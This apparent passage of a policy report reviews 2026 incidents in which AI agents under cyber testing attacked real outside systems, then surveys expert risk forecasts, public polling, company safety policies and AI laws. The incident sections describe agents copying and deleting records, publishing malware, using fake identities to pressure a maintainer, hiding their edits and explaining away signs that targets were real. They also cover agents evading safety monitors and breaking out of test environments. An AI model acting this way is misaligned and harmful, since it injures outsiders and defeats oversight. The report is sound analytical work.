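An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic's Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between the two companies, a configuration error had left internet access open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

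| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | Assumed that the system belonged to the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Copied and deleted user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was taking part |
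| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away as part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Misread the signs at first, then recognised a real company and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, again because of a configuration error. After failing to reach its target by permitted means, it looked for others. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

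In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement after testing how Mythos 5 had handled the evidence. Researchers showed new copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly reached that conclusion only 1% of the time during the incident.

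The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the attack. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. An explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had been reckless about possible harm.

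This reasoning could also mislead other AI systems. One of Anthropic's safety monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when it could not.

Clearer instructions might have been enough to stop Opus 4.7 from interacting with the real company's site. In replays, it did so about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

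When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the internal research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This made the original stop less encouraging than it had seemed in July.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that targeted outsiders or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

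In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several attempts failed only narrowly.

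AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, that nobody was monitoring the agents live, and that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some runs also led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. These errors cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

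In October, AISI (2026) examined alignment failures as a further cause, while maintaining that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

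CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. One careless company is unlikely to explain cases at four developers and a government institute, AISI. Commercial competition cannot fully explain them because AISI has no products or competitors, and an international testing body could make the same mistakes.

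### What the newer models did differently

Anthropic built two simulated tests to compare its models. In one, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted limits. In the other, a model could finish ordinary software work only by probing or breaking out of its test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out |
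|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so much of the apparent progress there comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which was unusually bad. The fall in attempts to break out is stronger evidence of progress. Anthropic warns against taking the exact rates too seriously, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

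A training experiment gives stronger evidence that technical work helps. Anthropic had developed exercises that set the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of these exercises. They scored how much the model distorted evidence to suit itself, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

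Anthropic had early versions of these exercises when it first trained Mythos 5, and it trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company was unsure how good the exercises were and suspected that they made the model lazy. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake that probably contributed to the misalignment, which would trace part of the model's behaviour to a decision by the organisation. Anthropic attributes that decision to usability and does not mention pressure from rivals, so it is weak evidence of race dynamics.

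Training can also make a model more likely to attack. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

It is less certain that the newer models would behave better outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models noticing that they were being tested. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model could also reach that conclusion when its surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 did.

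### Model or organisation?

All three cases involved failures of both containment and model behavior. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Even with internet access, a model that stopped when it encountered a real company would have done little harm.

These models were not behaving as their developers intended, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether aligned AI can cause a catastrophe. They fit the alignment-first view better, since they show that leading developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within limits. They also show that voluntary precautions had serious gaps.

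The incidents are weaker evidence that states must act together. Each organisation could isolate its tests, monitor its agents and improve its instructions without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at significant cost. But one company's precautions do not bind others, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

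Anthropic responded to the incidents by supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. A commentary in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* welcomed this but said a company would struggle to do it alone. It also said that companies should accept independent scrutiny of how they train their models in return.

### Who knew, and when

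| Case | Attack began | Tester found out | Tester told those affected | Tester told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

Apart from Anthropic's fourth case, the testers told the public within about a week of discovering the incidents. The longest delays came before anyone noticed them. The two companies that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. A duty to report, whether under national law or through a channel between governments such as the United States and China, would not have revealed these cases by itself, but a duty to monitor tests and search old records might have.

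OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and find cases that had gone unnoticed for months. If OpenAI had recognised the warning in late May and told other developers, those developers might have started looking almost two months earlier. That would have required staff to pass the warning on, and a rule that covered near misses inside a company before any outsider was harmed.

The clearest case for reporting across borders comes from late July. Anthropic, an American company, stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and learned the next day that Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. On 25 July, the same model began attacking outsiders in AISI's tests in Britain. An immediate warning to everyone testing the model might have led AISI to cut off internet access in time. But AISI had left access open even though OpenAI's disclosure was already public, so a warning might not have been enough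 without an obligation to act on it.

### What near misses can show

None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, or to the several million deaths that Chin uses as a threshold for a catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tests or to cheat on them, and investigators found no plan to take over anything larger. The cases are few, though, and most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible, which chose what to examine and publish. A company that never looked for such incidents would have none to disclose.

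Near misses are still informative because they show which steps towards a disaster are possible and what stopped the next one. We have known since July that hundreds of agents can organise an attack that nobody asked for. Someone could reasonably have doubted this before, but any plan for testing or using such agents now has to take it into account. In AISI's worst case, the last barrier was a maintainer who refused to approve some code. That is a good reason to add another barrier, even if nobody knows how often maintainers would fail.

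These incidents are not enough to estimate how likely such behaviour is. In its first report, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found actions beyond the limits of its test in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the two organisations used different models and tasks, counted different things and gave agents different access to the internet. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where filters and other safeguards are normally on. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face also influenced one another, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

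Even a reliable rate of break-ins would not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction, because it would cover only the first of the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki list, a dangerous failure of AI. Shared reporting rules could make that step measurable if they required testers to report how many runs they did and under what conditions, as well as which runs went wrong.

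## What experts and the public expect

Researchers cannot calculate the probability of catastrophe from the incidents of 2026, so they ask people to estimate it. Published estimates range from 0.08% to 50%, largely because researchers have asked different people about different outcomes.

### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior participant. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Some received invitations, some came through colleagues or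 professional networks, and others volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and experts rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included existential threats to humanity, but also events that caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. COVID-19 passed both thresholds without coming close to causing extinction. An expert who gave this level 20 points might therefore have been thinking of extinction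 or of a very expensive cyberattack.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These four risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
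|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the study's name for race dynamics. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The experts did not estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, and adding these figures up would not give it, because the risks overlap.

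The results give some support to the claim that serious risks remain even if alignment succeeds. Aligned AI could still concentrate power or put people out of work, and the experts expected both risks to stay high even after cost-effective measures were taken. Harm on this scale would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

The result for race dynamics is harder to interpret. The experts ranked this risk among the most severe, yet they expected pragmatic measures to more than halve the chance of catastrophe. That expectation would count against the need for a treaty if they had national regulation in mind, but in favour if they were thinking of an international agreement. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

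The experts also judged who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This division is normal in safety. For example, airline passengers suffer most from a crash, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. The experts rated all governance bodies as one group, so their answers don't distinguish national from international governance. Saeri and colleagues conclude that risks such as cyberattacks and racing may require international coordination, but they did not ask the panel which remedies would work.

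The experts volunteered for the study, so they may worry about AI risk more than other experts do. Each rated the risks closest to their own work. The panel was also mostly Western. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 167 were from North America or Europe and 17 were from Asia.

### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths.

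*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two possible futures. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, they put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that it would happen by 2031, if it happened, at 25%. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave higher figures for several single risks, although their threshold for deaths was far higher. They may have been more pessimistic, or they may have been thinking of gradual losses and damage to democracy, which their scale also covered.

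Forecasters can consider mass death unlikely and still think governance is necessary. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates depend on governments acting. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

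### Forecasts of extinction

The best-known forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters tried to persuade each other. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of about a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT.

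In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of the researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to attendees of a Harvard event on the subject. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 attendees of a gathering in February 2026.

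| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% | 50.5% |

The audience's median was ten times the researchers'. The question differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who go to an event on AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it. Selection may matter among the safety leaders too. One commenter on their survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, then gave them memos defending those ideas. Among the researchers, a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16% while the median was 5%, so either figure can be reported as the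 researchers' estimate.

The wording of a question can matter even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in the same series of surveys, researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when they predicted the full automation of labour instead of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. They think the survey is the largest of its kind so far. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about something that is already happening.

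Debate does little to narrow these differences. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. After a structured debate, the gap had narrowed by about one point. The two groups were closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for instance through a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

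Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but some of the experts' forecasts about AI's abilities can already be checked, and they were too cautious. In 2025, a quarter of the experts in one survey saw at most a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved using AI in November 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

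These experts misjudged the speed of progress, but they may still be right about the danger. Their forecasts for slow progress are now less relevant, and their estimate of mass death by 2100 was five times higher if progress was rapid. Progress in mathematics and software now looks more like the rapid scenario, although that scenario also requires AI to match people at physical work.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the researchers' question. These answers do not resolve the disagreement, because models learn from text that includes published surveys and the debate about them, so their answers are not an independent opinion.

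### What Americans want

Americans are gloomier about AI than experts, even though they don't think disaster is more likely. In the spring, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. But the public put the chance of the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 35%, while experts put it at 62%. Much of the public's unease is probably about other things, such as jobs.

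A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, fits this explanation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China.

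That poll came out in October, a month after reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. But demand for regulation was already high in March, when 74% of adults polled by Quinnipiac University (2026) said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", up from 69% a year earlier.

Support for a particular remedy depends on which alternatives the question offers. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported majority support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

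In June, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, most of which set a policy against the strongest objection to it. According to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. Someone who prefers standards can still accept a pause when a pollster offers nothing else.

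AI researchers may hold similar views. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. "Slowing or stopping" covers everything from longer safety tests to a worldwide halt.

### Opinion on international rules

The most direct evidence on international governance comes from a survey of Americans in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Respondents considered US dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, but they preferred oversight by multinational bodies and by partnerships between governments and companies.

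The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found support for an international role. When it asked American adults who should decide how advanced AI develops, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Technology companies came fourth. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so the wording of its survey deserves a close look, but Sargent and colleagues found a similar openness to international bodies. Signatures on public statements calling for a prohibition are much weaker evidence of general opinion, since only supporters sign.

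Voters also seem willing to accept some drawbacks of stricter AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, most American voters chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. An agreement with inspections would have other drawbacks, such as letting foreign officials into American data centres. People who like the idea of international oversight might change their minds after seeing these drawbacks described in a survey question or an opponent's advertisement.

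These are all polls of Americans, and an international agreement would also need China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in both countries about the risks and how best to address them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but raises the hope of unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. In a trust dilemma, such agreement among experts would be worth knowing about, but it would reassure a government only if the other country's leaders listened to their experts.

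## How company policies and national laws have worked

Some of the safety rules that American voters want already exist. Leading AI developers publish safety policies, several US states and the European Union have made parts of those policies compulsory, and China regulates AI services offered to its public. The remaining risk depends mainly on what these measures require when safety would slow a developer down.

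### How a company safety policy works

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and name the safeguards a model needs at each one. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, required specific safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed protection against misuse and enough security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Another threshold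 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached it needed the same security, and the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

If thorough testing could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it and add safeguards. But the company had not yet specified the safeguards for some later thresholds, including the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme.

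The policy changed behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports that it built better filters for dangerous content in order to comply, and that it activated the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic's safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so adopting them did not show what the company would do if safety became very expensive.

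### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

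Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ greatly for AI that could greatly accelerate research. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal it to cause one. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour and publish the results.

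Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the race models predict strong pressure to cut safety.

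Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

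Anthropic also cited competition as a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the revised policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. That description is fair, but it also means that the company could rewrite the promise before the promise became hard to keep.

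The revision strengthened some other duties. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover unreleased models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

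### Can one company hold back alone?

Anthropic's decision shows that a company with a reputation for safety was unwilling to promise a pause that its competitors might not match. It does not prove, as is often claimed, that one company cannot hold back alone, because no careful developer had paused and lost its position. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

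Nine months later, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

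Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's share price, 11 days after the company's stock market debut, is weak evidence of how many customers or researchers it would lose during a long pause.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly better model in research to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company is therefore trying, on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. This is a crude measure of how much competition limits a cautious developer, though it is based on an actual decision. One company can hold back for weeks, but whether it could do so for a year is untested.

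### What insiders ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It concerns AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the ability to slow down later, which someone could support without thinking it was already time to do so. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

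OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September, arguing in *An Alien Mind* that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, but Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He wants governments to turn voluntary safety policies into compulsory conditions for further development, which auditors, national agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

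Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic said this would not make a model safe. Axios did not measure how common these views are, but the employees who hold them are among the few people who have seen the models.

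The companies also have something to gain from such calls. A developer that asks governments to slow everyone down looks responsible and can keep racing until they do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. The day it published the essay, the company announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. Pachocki says that OpenAI focuses on automating AI research because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, and a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordination with China on safety but wants to keep the export controls that hold back Chinese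 developers.

Companies' self-interest is a good reason to examine each proposal, especially whether it would bind the company that makes it. Some proposals would, such as Amodei's request for compulsory testing and a government power to block models, described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Government power of that kind has already interrupted customers' access to Anthropic's models and may have lost the company money. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The argument about competitive pressure does not depend on the companies' sincerity, because the race models assume that developers pursue their own interests.

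### What the laws require

Anthropic says the principles behind its own and other companies' policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main legal duties in California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Applies from | Whom it binds | Main duties |
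|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
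| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Companies that offer services to the public in mainland China | Control content and, for services that could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and register |

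The American laws mainly require companies to disclose their precautions. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and then requires it to follow that framework. A developer can weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A change like Anthropic's would therefore be lawful. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold and far less for the leading ones.

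The European Commission has more power. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The delay leaves people less protected against the smaller harms that Kasirzadeh fears could accumulate. It hardly affects the risk of an AI takeover, because separate rules cover the most capable models.

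China's 2023 measures mainly addressed public content, including politically sensitive content. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms and the labelling of AI-generated material. China has no general AI law yet, but its economic planning agency promised in November to speed up legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

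At the federal level, the United States relies mostly on cooperation. In May, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced agreements under which government experts can test models in classified settings, often with safeguards reduced or removed. A White House framework for reviewing models before release followed in August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that only a select group would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected to the secrecy. Keeping the framework secret may protect sensitive tests, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has met the framework's standard.

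### Where the laws stop

Most of these rules take effect when a company offers a model to someone else. China's measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. The EU's duties apply once a model is put on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research could fall outside them. SB 53 also requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office. But the state cannot order a company to stop using a model internally. If developers keep their most dangerous models for themselves, as some of their employees have suggested, the weakest rules will apply to those models.

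None of the five laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable a model it may train. Amodei now wants legislation to set such limits, with mandatory risk assessments for internal training runs and a limit on how quickly AI can improve its successors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

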